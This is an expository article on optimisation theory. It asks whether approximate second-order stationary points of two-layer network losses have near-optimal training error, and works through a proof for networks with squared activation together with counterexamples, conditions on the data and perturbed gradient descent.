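# Whether approximate second-order stationary points of neural network losses have near-optimal training error

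## Stationary points, curvature and training error

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training means choosing weights that bring the network's outputs close to the known answers, or labels, for a set of examples. The usual method is some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight and moves all the weights slightly downhill. The process slows to a halt wherever the slope is close to zero. If the error were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, any such place would be the bottom. For neural networks the error usually isn't convex, so a flat place may be the bottom, a hollow partway up, or a pass between two hills.

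Curvature distinguishes some of these cases. At a typical saddle point, the loss surface curves downward in some direction, which a training algorithm can follow to escape. Training therefore tends to end at points where the surface is nearly level and does not curve sharply downward in any direction. Optimisation theorists call these approximate second-order stationary points, and the question is when such a point must have low training error.

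### The network and its loss

The simplest networks that raise the question have two layers. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of $m$ hidden units has its own weight vector $w_i$, forms the inner product $w_i^\top x$, and applies a fixed function $\varphi$, the activation. The network then adds up the results with output weights $a_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\varphi(w_i^\top x).$$

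Common activations are the ReLU, $\max(t,0)$, and the S-shaped sigmoid. The squared activation $\varphi(t)=t^2$ is rare in practice but makes the algebra tractable, and $\varphi(t)=t$ gives a linear network. In some results the output weights are also trained, while in others they are fixed in advance.

Given $n$ training examples $(x_j,y_j)$, the residual $\delta_j=f(x_j)-y_j$ is the amount by which the network misses label $j$. The training loss, or training error, is the average squared residual up to a constant factor:

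$$L=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j^2 .$$

Put all the adjustable weights into one long vector $w$. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of first derivatives, and the Hessian $\nabla^2L(w)$ is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives. For a direction $e$ of length one and a small step $t$,

$$L(w+te)\approx L(w)+t\,e^\top\nabla L(w)+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,e^\top\nabla^2L(w)\,e .$$

The curvature of the loss $L$ at $w$ along a unit vector $e$ is $e^\top\nabla^2L(w)\,e$. Its minimum over all directions is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\min}$. If no eigenvalue is negative, the Hessian is positive semidefinite, and to second order the loss does not curve downward in any direction.

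### Kinds of flat point

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is exactly zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a global minimum if no point does. A local minimum with higher loss than the global minimum is called a bad local minimum (also "spurious" or "sub-optimal").

Here, a saddle is any stationary point that isn't a local minimum, including local maxima. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) explicitly adopts this loose usage, which is harmless when the aim is to decrease the loss. A saddle is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, and degenerate otherwise.

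A loss with two weights shows a strict saddle:

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2 .$$

This is the training loss of the smallest linear network, with one hidden unit and one example whose input and label both equal 1. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, use the same function, without the ½, as their first example of a nonconvex loss with no bad local minimum. Its derivatives are

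$$\nabla L=\begin{pmatrix}(uv-1)v\\(uv-1)u\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla^2L=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&2uv-1\\2uv-1&u^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. The Hessian there has zeros on the diagonal and $-1$ off it, so its eigenvalues are $+1$ and $-1$, and the origin is a strict saddle. The eigenvalue $-1$ corresponds to the direction $u=v$. Along $u=v=t$ the loss is $\tfrac12-t^2+\tfrac12t^4$, which decreases as $t$ moves away from zero. The only other stationary points lie on the curve $uv=1$, where the loss is zero.

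At a degenerate saddle, the function decreases along some path, but this can't be detected from the second derivatives. The simplest example is $w^3$ at $w=0$. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) gives a harder one, $x^2y+y^2$ at the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the function does not decrease at first along any straight line through the origin. But along the parabola $y=-x^2/2$, it equals $-x^4/4$.

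### Allowing for approximation

Algorithms running for finitely many steps rarely reach a gradient of exactly zero, so the definition needs some slack. Suppose the Hessian changes at a bounded rate: for some constant $\rho$, its values at two points differ (in spectral norm) by at most $\rho$ times the distance between them. Then $w$ is an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point if

$$\|\nabla L(w)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2L(w)\big)\ge-\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}.$$

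The square root in the curvature tolerance comes from matching it to the gradient tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the curvature in some direction is $-\gamma$, it stays negative for a distance of at least $\gamma/\rho$, because the Hessian changes at rate at most $\rho$. Take a step of that length, forwards or backwards, whichever way the gradient does not oppose. The second-order term lowers the loss by $\gamma^3/(2\rho^2)$ and the third-order error raises it by at most $\gamma^3/(6\rho^2)$, so the loss falls by at least $\gamma^3/(3\rho^2)$. Over the same step, the curvature changes the slope by something of order $\gamma^2/\rho$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $\gamma=\sqrt{\rho\varepsilon}$.

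Some papers use two unrelated tolerances, one for the gradient and one for the curvature. Some results use only the curvature condition, so $\varepsilon$ is the curvature tolerance and "nearly positive semidefinite" means that the Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon$. For many network losses, no single value of $\rho$ works for all weights. Even for $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, a polynomial of degree four, the Hessian changes faster farther from the origin, so the definition only makes sense on a bounded region.

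Theorists study approximate second-order stationary points more than local minima because algorithms can find such points efficiently. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent with small random perturbations finds an $\varepsilon$-second-order stationary point in almost the same number of steps as plain gradient descent needs to make the gradient small. By contrast, even deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard for general polynomials of degree four or higher, according to the classification in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020).

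### Three claims that are easy to run together

Papers on loss surfaces prove statements that sound alike and differ a good deal in strength.

- The local-minimum claim: every local minimum is global.
- The exact claim: every exact second-order stationary point (zero gradient, positive semidefinite Hessian) is a global minimum.
- The approximate claim: every approximate second-order stationary point is near-optimal, meaning that its loss exceeds the lowest value the network can reach by at most a stated amount, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$.

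Each claim implies the one above it. An exact second-order stationary point is also an approximate one for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so the approximate claim implies that it has no excess loss. Every local minimum is an exact second-order stationary point, since a negative Hessian eigenvalue would give a direction in which the loss decreases.

The reverse implications don't hold. Deriving the exact claim from the local-minimum claim also requires showing that every saddle is strict. Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, therefore state "all local minima are global" and "all saddles are strict" as separate properties and prove both for their network. Deriving the approximate claim from the exact claim requires quantifying the negative curvature at and around saddles and showing that it is strong enough for the test to detect.

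The two-weight loss also satisfies the approximate claim. Its gradient has norm $|uv-1|\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. Suppose this is at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon\le0.1$. If $|uv-1|>\tfrac12$, then $u^2+v^2<4\varepsilon^2$, and the curvature in the direction $u=v$ is below $-1+6\varepsilon^2\le-0.94$. A point whose Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-0.9$ must therefore have $|uv-1|\le\tfrac12$. Then $u^2+v^2\ge2uv\ge1$, so the gradient condition gives $|uv-1|\le\varepsilon$, and the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$.

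### Three ways to fail

The approximate claim is false if the loss has a bad local minimum, which can happen even with one squared unit. For the same single example with input and label 1, training both the hidden weight $u$ and the output weight $v$ gives the loss $\tfrac12(vu^2-1)^2$. At $u=0$, $v=-1$, the output is 0 and the loss is ½. At every nearby point, $v$ is still negative, so the output is at most zero and the loss is at least ½. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so this point passes the exact test, although the loss is zero at $u=v=1$. Sun and colleagues report that a one-unit network trained on one example with nonzero input and label has no bad local minima exactly when the activation has no local minimum or maximum at a point where it equals zero. The activation $t^2$ violates this condition at $t=0$, while $t^2+1$ satisfies it and therefore gives no bad local minima.

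A degenerate saddle is also a counterexample to the claim. Linear networks with one hidden layer have none, but $\tfrac12(uvw-1)^2$, which has three weights instead of two, has one at the origin. In *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021) tested whether the distinction matters in training. They fitted a five-layer linear network to random data with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, starting each run at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam escaped strict saddles quickly. Near degenerate ones, the loss usually stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data, and Achour and colleagues point out that someone who stopped the run there could not tell the plateau from a global minimum. Because the starting points were hand-picked, the experiment shows how a degenerate saddle affects a run that comes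 near it, but not how often ordinary training comes near one.

The subtlest failure is a strict saddle with very weak negative curvature. Changing the input in the two-weight example from 1 to a small positive number $x$ makes the loss $\tfrac12(xuv-1)^2$. The origin is still a strict saddle with loss ½, and the network can still reach zero loss at $uv=1/x$, but the Hessian eigenvalues at the origin are now $\pm x$. With $x=0.001$ and a curvature tolerance of 0.01, the origin therefore counts as an approximate second-order stationary point. For every positive $x$, all exact second-order stationary points are global minima, but no single positive tolerance rules out the origin for every $x$.

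In cases like this, the approximate claim can be recovered with a bound that depends on the data. Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, prove one for a two-layer network with squared activation and output weights of both signs. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian lies below $-\varepsilon$, the loss is at most $nd\varepsilon^2/(4\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ measures how well conditioned the inputs are (roughly, how far their pairwise products are from being linearly dependent). The loss at the origin in the small example has the same form, $\lambda_{\min}^2/(2x^2)$. A similar result holds for matrix factorisation, a closely related problem. For writing a matrix of known rank as $UU^\top$, Jin and colleagues (2017) show that every point has a gradient above a fixed threshold, has a Hessian eigenvalue below minus one third of the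 target's smallest nonzero singular value, or is close to a global minimum. The eigenvalue margin is tiny when the target is badly conditioned.

Weak curvature can also arise within a single loss function, far from the origin. The function $w^2/(1+w^2)$ has only one stationary point, the global minimum at zero, so the exact claim holds. At $w=10$ its value is 0.99, but its slope is about 0.002 and its curvature about $-0.0006$, and both approach zero as $w$ grows. Confining the weights to a bounded region removes this problem, and a continuity argument then shows that the approximate claim holds for some tolerance. However, the argument doesn't determine the tolerance, which a user needs to decide when to stop training.

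For the same reason, theorems that hold "for almost all" weights or problems need careful reading. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, every stationary point outside a set of measure zero (a set with no volume) fits the training data exactly, but acknowledges that gradient descent may still approach a stationary point inside that set from outside. In the two-weight loss, the origin is itself a set of measure zero, yet the points around it with small gradient fill a disc. *Smoothed analysis for low-rank solutions to semidefinite programs in quadratic penalty form* (Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same difficulty for sets of problems rather than sets of weights. For optimisation over matrices of the form $UU^\top$, it shows that exact second-order stationary points are globally optimal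 for almost every cost matrix. Around the exceptional cost matrices, though, there can be a small region of positive volume where approximate second-order stationary points are bad. Adding a little random noise to the cost matrix, along with conditions on the rank and the residuals, gives a guarantee for approximate points as well.

### Low loss, or only the lowest available

Near-optimal training error can be far from zero. Du and Lee study a network with squared activations and every output weight fixed at $+1$. Its output is a sum of squares, so on a single example with label $-1$ its lowest possible loss is ½, reached when it outputs 0. Even for such an example, their theorem guarantees that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, provided that $m\ge d$ and the loss includes weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights). Output weights of both signs allow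 negative outputs, but the network still computes a quadratic form in the input, however many units it has. This form has $d(d+1)/2$ free coefficients, so the network cannot fit arbitrary labels on more examples than that. Any guarantee of near-zero loss therefore includes an assumption that the network can fit the labels, and the bound of Ge and colleagues gets this from requiring $\sigma>0$.

The general definitions do not settle whether approximate second-order stationary points have near-optimal training error, and recent work still answers the question one model at a time. In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) analyse a model that predicts the next token of a text from the current one, using learned vectors much shorter than the vocabulary. They note that reaching an approximate second-order stationary point does not guarantee accurate prediction.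 They then prove that, if the vector length is at least a constant times the square root of the vocabulary size, all such points in the region training reaches have less than one eighth of the excess loss of uniform guessing. Their argument depends on the curvature of that model's loss, so it would not transfer to a ReLU network. The activation, the signs of the output weights, the number of layers and the conditioning of the data can each change the answer, so each network needs its own analysis.

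## Squared activation with outputs of both signs: why a nearly positive semidefinite Hessian forces low loss

Ge and colleagues give the cleanest positive answer. Their bound covers squared activation with output weights of both signs and uses only the curvature of the loss. It requires well-conditioned data and slightly more than twice as many hidden units as input coordinates. The proof uses little more than linear algebra and is short enough to give in full.

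### The statement

The network's output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,(w_i^\top x)^2 .$$

The number of hidden units $m$ is even. Half of the output weights $a_i$ are fixed at $+1$ and the other half at $-1$, so training changes only the hidden weights $w_i$, written together as $W$. With $f$ now standing for the loss rather than the network's output,

$$f(W)=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j^2,\qquad \delta_j=\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i(w_i^\top x_j)^2-y_j .$$

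This is half of the loss $L$ defined earlier, and the factor ¼ only keeps the derivatives tidy.

The condition on the data involves the tensor square of each input $x$, which is the matrix $xx^\top$ written as a single column of $d^2$ entries. Let $X$ be the $d^2\times n$ matrix whose columns are the $n$ tensor squares, and let $\sigma$ be its smallest singular value, so that $\|Xv\|\ge\sigma\|v\|$ for every vector $v$. Then $\sigma$ is positive exactly when the tensor squares are linearly independent.

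The theorem: suppose $m\ge 2d+2$ and $\sigma>0$. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian of $f$ at $W$ is below $-\varepsilon$, then

$$f(W)\le\frac{nd\,\varepsilon^2}{4\sigma^2}.$$

(The paper's appendix has $d\sigma^2$ in the denominator, a misprint for $4\sigma^2$.) The bound implies that at any point where the loss is $f$, the Hessian has an eigenvalue at or below $-2\sigma\sqrt{f/(nd)}$.

The network is small for a result of this kind. With 100 input coordinates, it needs 202 hidden units, or 20,200 trainable weights, and the theorem can apply to as many as 5,050 examples. That is four weights per example, and this ratio at the largest possible $n$ is the same for every $d$. Ge and colleagues contrast this network size with earlier guarantees for very wide networks, which needed at least as many hidden units as examples.

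### Splitting the Hessian in two

Move every weight vector a little, from $w_i$ to $w_i+tz_i$. Because the activation is a square, the residual on example $j$ becomes exactly

$$\delta_j+2t\,p_j+t^2q_j,\qquad p_j=\sum_i a_i(w_i^\top x_j)(z_i^\top x_j),\quad q_j=\sum_i a_i(z_i^\top x_j)^2 .$$

Squaring this and collecting the terms in $t^2$ gives $4p_j^2+2\delta_jq_j$. The Hessian's quadratic form is twice the coefficient of $t^2$ in the loss, so after averaging it equals

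$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,z_i^\top M z_i\;+\;\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j^2,\qquad\text{where}\quad M=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\,x_jx_j^\top .$$

The residual matrix $M$ is the average of the matrices $x_jx_j^\top$, with the residuals as weights. It is symmetric and $d \times d$, regardless of the number of hidden units. Its spectral norm $\|M\|$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

The second term is a sum of squares and can't be negative. Any negative curvature therefore comes from the first term, which is at least $-\|M\|\sum_i\|z_i\|^2$. So the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is never below $-\|M\|$, which is half of what we need for the theorem.

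### Cancelling the squares

We must also show that the Hessian reaches $-\|M\|$, which requires a direction in which the first term is as negative as possible and all the squares vanish.

Let $z$ be a unit eigenvector of $M$ whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, and suppose first that this eigenvalue is negative. Use only the units with output weight $+1$. There are at least $d+1$ of them and their weight vectors live in $d$ dimensions, so the vectors are linearly dependent: some coefficients $u_i$, not all zero, satisfy $\sum_i u_iw_i=0$. Scale them so that $\sum_iu_i^2=1$, and move each positive unit by $z_i=u_iz$, leaving the negative units alone. For every example,

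$$p_j=(z^\top x_j)\Big(\sum_i u_iw_i\Big)^{\!\top}x_j=0 .$$

The squares are gone, and what remains is $\sum_iu_i^2\,z^\top Mz=-\|M\|$. If the extreme eigenvalue of $M$ is positive, do the same with the units whose output weight is $-1$, which flips the sign. Either way,

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2f(W)\big)=-\|M\| .$$

This holds at every $W$, for any labels and any inputs.

The move has a simple meaning. The network computes the quadratic form $x^\top Ax$ with $A=\sum_ia_iw_iw_i^\top$, and a step of length $t$ in the direction just built changes $A$ to exactly $A\pm t^2zz^\top$. The cross terms cancel because $\sum_iu_iw_i=0$. So the spare unit lets the network add a new squared feature, with whichever sign it needs, without disturbing what it already computes. Along the whole line the loss is

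$$f(W)-\frac{t^2}{2}\|M\|+\frac{t^4}{4n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z^\top x_j)^4 ,$$

which falls at first whether $t$ is positive or negative.

Extra width gives the Hessian more directions of negative curvature. With $m/2$ units of each sign, the cancelling coefficients form a space of dimension at least $m/2-d$, and each nonzero eigenvalue of $M$ contributes that many negative directions. Ge and colleagues note that this is why using more units than the theorem requires helps in practice. They used 3,000 units on images for which 1,570 would have been enough.

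### From a small residual matrix to small residuals

It remains to show that $M$ can't be small while the residuals are large. Written as a column, $M$ is $\frac1nX\delta$, where $\delta$ is the vector of all $n$ residuals. Let $\|M\|_F$ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rearranging a matrix into a column does not change this sum, so

$$\|M\|_F=\frac1n\|X\delta\|\ge\frac{\sigma}{n}\|\delta\| .$$

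The squared Frobenius norm is also the sum of the $d$ squared eigenvalues of $M$, hence at most $d\|M\|^2$. Putting these together,

$$f(W)=\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{4n}\le\frac{n}{4\sigma^2}\|M\|_F^2\le\frac{nd}{4\sigma^2}\|M\|^2 .$$

If the Hessian has no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon$, then $\|M\|\le\varepsilon$, and the theorem follows.

Any looseness in the bound comes from the two inequalities in the last line. The first is tight only if the residuals point along the direction that $X$ shrinks most, and the second only if all the eigenvalues of $M$ have the same absolute value.

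When $\sigma>0$, an exactly positive semidefinite Hessian gives $\varepsilon=0$ and therefore zero loss, so this loss has no bad local minima or degenerate saddles. It also has no plateau far from the origin like the one in $w^2/(1+w^2)$, because the bound holds with the same constant for all $W$.

### Why $d+1$ units of each sign, and why the gradient never appears

The proof does not require a small gradient. The slope of the loss along the escape direction is $z^\top M\sum_ia_iu_iw_i$, which is zero by the choice of $u$. The escape direction is therefore perpendicular to the gradient, whatever the gradient is, so the test works equally well at points where training would not have stopped.

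With only $d$ units of each sign this breaks down, because $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be independent and then nothing cancels. A case with two weights is enough to see it. Take $d=1$, one unit of each sign, and a single example with input 1 and label $-1$, which gives the loss

$$f=\tfrac14\,(w_1^2-w_2^2+1)^2 .$$

At $w_1=0$, $w_2=1/\sqrt2$ the residual is ½ and the loss is 1/16. The Hessian there is ½ times the identity matrix, so it is positive definite and the curvature test passes with $\varepsilon=0$. The point isn't stationary, though: the slope in $w_2$ is about $-0.35$. Adding a second negative unit with weight zero would restore the theorem's conclusion, since that unit has curvature $-½$ at the same point. (The theorem also asks for a second positive unit, which matters when the residual has the opposite sign.)

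A result that also uses the gradient can therefore hold with fewer units. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017) requires only $m\ge2d$ for exact second-order stationary points, but does not quantify how negative the curvature is at the saddles.

### Which data sets have positive $\sigma$

Full column rank requires at most $d(d+1)/2$ examples. Every tensor square is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, which has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, so any larger collection of tensor squares is linearly dependent. The same limit applies to fitting arbitrary labels.

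Up to that size, almost every choice of inputs works, which Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove by finding one that does. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The $e_i$ and the sums $e_i+e_k$ for $i<k$ make $d(d+1)/2$ vectors, and their tensor squares are linearly independent. Only the tensor square of $e_i+e_k$ has a nonzero entry in position $(i,k)$, so it can't appear in a linear relation. That leaves the tensor squares of the $e_i$, each of which has its single nonzero entry in a different place. For smaller $n$, any $n$ of these vectors work.

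Since $X$ has full column rank for the inputs above, it has full column rank for almost every choice of inputs. The sum of the squared determinants of all $n\times n$ submatrices of $X$ is a polynomial in the coordinates of the inputs, and it equals zero exactly when $X$ lacks full column rank. This polynomial is nonzero at the inputs above, so it isn't the zero polynomial, and its zero set therefore has measure zero.

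Real data can easily fall in the exceptional set. An input and its negative have the same tensor square, so a data set containing both has $\sigma=0$, and the network must give them the same output. If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, the diagonal of $xx^\top$ is always the same, so at most $d(d-1)/2+1$ tensor squares can be independent. A coordinate that is zero in every example, such as a corner pixel in scanned digits, also lowers the maximum number of independent tensor squares. Ge and colleagues added slight noise to their images of handwritten digits to make the condition hold.

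"Almost every" also gives no lower bound on $\sigma$, and the loss bound depends on $\sigma^2$. *Extremal Eigenvalues of Random Kernel Matrices with Polynomial Scaling* (Kogan, Nandy and Huang, 2024) gives one for random inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 whose higher moments do not grow too fast. If $n$ stays a fixed fraction below $d^2/2$, then for large $d$ the smallest singular value $\sigma$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt n$. The factor $n$ in the loss bound then cancels, leaving a constant times $d\varepsilon^2$.

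The constant in the bound grows as the data set size $n$ approaches the limit. Calculating it from the proof by Kogan and colleagues gives roughly $f\le0.73\,d\varepsilon^2$ when $n$ is half of $d^2/2$, and roughly $f\le43\,d\varepsilon^2$ when $n$ is 90% of $d^2/2$. So a data set can be comfortably within the theorem's size limit and still need a much smaller curvature tolerance to guarantee the same loss.

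The same matrix appears in the problem of whether an ellipsoid centred at the origin can pass through $n$ random points. *The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions* (Bandeira, Lu and Nizić-Nikolac, 2026) studies this problem for Gaussian inputs rescaled to length one. The matrix $X^\top X$, whose entries are the squared inner products $(x_j^\top x_k)^2$, has one very large eigenvalue because all tensor squares of unit vectors share a component along the identity matrix. The paper finds that, after subtracting this shared part, the rest is well conditioned with high probability until $n\approx d^2/2$. Adding the shared part back can only raise eigenvalues, so $\sigma$ stays above a positive constant over the same range.

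### The convex problem underneath

What happens when $\sigma=0$, for instance with more than $d(d+1)/2$ examples? The loss depends on the weights only through $A=\sum_ia_iw_iw_i^\top$, so $f(W)=g(A)$ with

$$g(A)=\frac1{4n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j^\top Ax_j-y_j)^2 .$$

As a function of $A$ this is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is convex. Its gradient is

$$\nabla g(A)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\,x_jx_j^\top=\tfrac12M .$$

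The residual matrix is thus twice the gradient of the convex function $g$, and $M=0$ means that $A$ minimises $g$ over all symmetric matrices. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues use this observation for arbitrary data. Combined with $\lambda_{\min}=-\|M\|$, it shows that any point with an exactly positive semidefinite Hessian gives the best quadratic fit to the data, whatever the inputs, labels and number of examples. The loss at that point is the error of the best quadratic fit, which may be large.

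The approximate claim survives as well, with a different constant. Let $f^*$ be the lowest loss, $\delta^*$ the residuals of a best fit, and $\sigma_+$ the smallest nonzero singular value of $X$. At the best fit $M=0$, so $X\delta^*=0$. The difference $\delta-\delta^*$ is a difference between the outputs of two quadratic forms, which puts it in the row space of $X$. There it is perpendicular to $\delta^*$, and $X$ shrinks it by a factor of $\sigma_+$ at worst. The argument of the previous proof then gives

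$$f(W)-f^*=\frac{\|\delta-\delta^*\|^2}{4n}\le\frac{nd\,\varepsilon^2}{4\sigma_+^2}.$$

Full column rank therefore matters for reaching zero loss, but near-optimality in the broader sense needs no assumption about the data except about the size of $\sigma_+$.

Convexity also gives a bound with no singular value in it. For a least-squares problem, the excess loss is exactly half the inner product of the gradient with $A-A^*$, where $A^*$ is any best-fitting matrix. Since the gradient is $M/2$ and $\|M\|\le\varepsilon$,

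$$f(W)-f^*\le\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\|A-A^*\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the absolute values of the eigenvalues. This is linear in $\varepsilon$ instead of quadratic, so it is weaker for very small tolerances. But it shows when bad conditioning does harm: the best fit has to be far away, which usually means that it needs large weights.

### Three examples in the plane

Take $d=2$, $m=6$ and three inputs: $e_1$, $e_2$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$, the unit vector halfway between them. Three is the largest number of examples the theorem allows in two dimensions. The squared inner products give

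$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1$ and $1\pm1/\sqrt2$. So $\sigma^2=1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.293$, and the theorem says $f\le5.12\,\varepsilon^2$.

Give the examples the labels $1$, $-1$ and $0$, and start with all weights at zero. Every output is 0, the residuals are $-1$, $1$ and $0$, and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac13&0\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix},\qquad f=\tfrac16 .$$

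The gradient is zero here, so plain gradient descent would not move, but the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is $-\tfrac13$. Setting $\varepsilon=\tfrac13$ gives a bound of 0.57, while the true loss is 0.17. The gap comes entirely from $\sigma$, because the residual vector $(-1,1,0)$ is an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue 1, and replacing 0.293 by 1 in the bound gives exactly the true loss, $\tfrac16$. With the labels $1$, $1$ and $-\sqrt2$, which point along the weak direction, $\|M\|$ is again $\tfrac13$ but the loss is $\tfrac13$, so the gap is much smaller.

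The eigenvector $e_1$ of $M$ has a negative eigenvalue, so moving a positive unit along it lowers the loss. With one positive unit at $te_1$, the loss is $\tfrac16-\tfrac16t^2+\tfrac5{48}t^4$, which falls to 0.1 at $t^2=0.8$. Moving a negative unit along $e_2$ as well lowers the loss further. With the positive unit at $e_1$ and the negative unit at $e_2$, the network outputs $x_1^2-x_2^2$ and fits all three labels.

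Rotating the third input to 0.1 radian from $e_1$, with the labels unchanged, lowers the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ to about 0.0099 and raises the factor in the bound from 5.12 to about 151. Guaranteeing a loss of 0.01 would then require a curvature tolerance of 0.008 instead of 0.044. As the angle $\theta$ between the third input and $e_1$ shrinks, the factor grows like $1.5/\theta^2$.

The loss can come close to this bound. With one positive unit at $e_1/\sqrt2$, one negative unit at $e_2$ and the other four at zero, the network outputs about ½ on both of the nearly parallel inputs, whose labels are 1 and 0. The loss is 0.040, while the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is only $-0.019$ and the gradient has length about 0.02. The bound at this curvature is 0.055. With the third input in its original place, the same curvature would have forced the loss below 0.002.

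The network could fit the labels exactly, but to tell two such similar inputs apart it needs a matrix $A$ with off-diagonal entries near $-4.9$, whereas the original data needed none. If the third input moves to $e_1$, no quadratic form can satisfy both labels, and the best fit outputs ½ for both, with loss $1/24\approx0.042$. Here $\sigma=0$ but $\sigma_+=1$, so the excess loss is at most $1.5\,\varepsilon^2$. Exact duplicates with conflicting labels therefore raise the lowest loss without spoiling the curvature test. The test is unreliable for near-duplicates with conflicting labels because a fit that separates them exists, but the loss has almost no curvature in the direction of that fit.

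### Test error, other activations and trained output weights

The theorem concerns only training loss. If we drop the third example from the data above and keep $e_1$ and $e_2$ with labels 1 and $-1$, zero training loss requires the diagonal entries of $A$ to be 1 and $-1$ but leaves the off-diagonal entry free. The output at $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ equals that entry, so networks with zero training loss can predict any number there. Ge and colleagues left test error and more standard activations as open problems.

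The square enters the proof twice. Its first derivative is linear, so the single condition $\sum_iu_iw_i=0$, which is $d$ equations, removes the squared term for all examples at once. For a general activation $\varphi$ the corresponding condition is

$$\sum_i a_iu_i\,\varphi'(w_i^\top x_j)=0\quad\text{for every example } j ,$$

which is $n$ equations and so takes about $n$ units of each sign. The square's second derivative is also constant. For other activations, $\varphi''(w_i^\top x_j)$ multiplies each residual by a factor that depends on the unit and the example and may change sign, so no single matrix $M$ controls the curvature. For a ReLU, $\varphi''$ is zero except at the kink, and the term that supplied all the negative curvature disappears.

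Training the output weights is a smaller change, and much of the argument still holds. Suppose that at some point in parameter space, at least $d+1$ output weights are above some $\alpha > 0$ and at least $d+1$ are below $-\alpha$. The same construction, using the hidden weights alone, still gives a direction with curvature at most $-\alpha\|M\|$, and the loss bound holds with $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in place of $\varepsilon$. But training may shrink the output weights or leave them all with one sign.

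Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025) show in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* that bad local minima can occur at every width. If the target function is positive everywhere, any point with all hidden weights zero and all output weights negative is a bad local minimum, for the same reason as in the one-unit example $\tfrac12(vu^2-1)^2$. It is still possible to leave such a point without ever increasing the loss. While a unit's hidden weights are zero, its output weight can rise from negative to positive without changing the loss, and the hidden weights can then grow. Arjevani and colleagues prove that once $m\ge d$, every region below a given loss level contains points with loss arbitrarily close to the minimum. But a test of local curvature cannot detect a path that is flat at first.

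They also show that these points can affect training. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the quantity $a_i^2-\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2$ stays constant for each unit. If it starts positive, $a_i$ can never reach zero, so it keeps its sign. If this holds for every unit and all the output weights start positive, the network can never produce a negative output. It then never reaches the global minimum when the target is negative, however wide it is. Such starting points fill a region of positive volume, but when each output weight gets a random sign, the chance that all of them agree shrinks quickly as the width grows.

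## Whether training reaches such a point

A bound that holds wherever the Hessian is nearly positive semidefinite is useful only if training reaches such a point. Plain gradient descent can fail to do so. If every weight of the squared-activation network starts at zero, the gradient is also zero, and the weights never change, whatever the labels are. A small random perturbation moves the weights away from zero, and with modest additions to the method, training is guaranteed to reach a point where the bound holds.

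### Perturbed gradient descent

In 2017 Jin and colleagues analysed the following procedure.

1. Take ordinary gradient steps of a fixed size while the gradient is larger than a threshold.
2. When the gradient falls below the threshold, and the last kick was long enough ago, record the current point and jump to a random point in a small ball around it.
3. Take a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps from there.
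4. If the loss has dropped by a set amount since the recorded point, carry on. Otherwise stop and return the recorded point.

The procedure tests the curvature indirectly, without computing a Hessian. It stops when perturbing the parameters doesn't lead to a drop in the loss, because a perturbation near a point with strong negative curvature would almost certainly have led to one.

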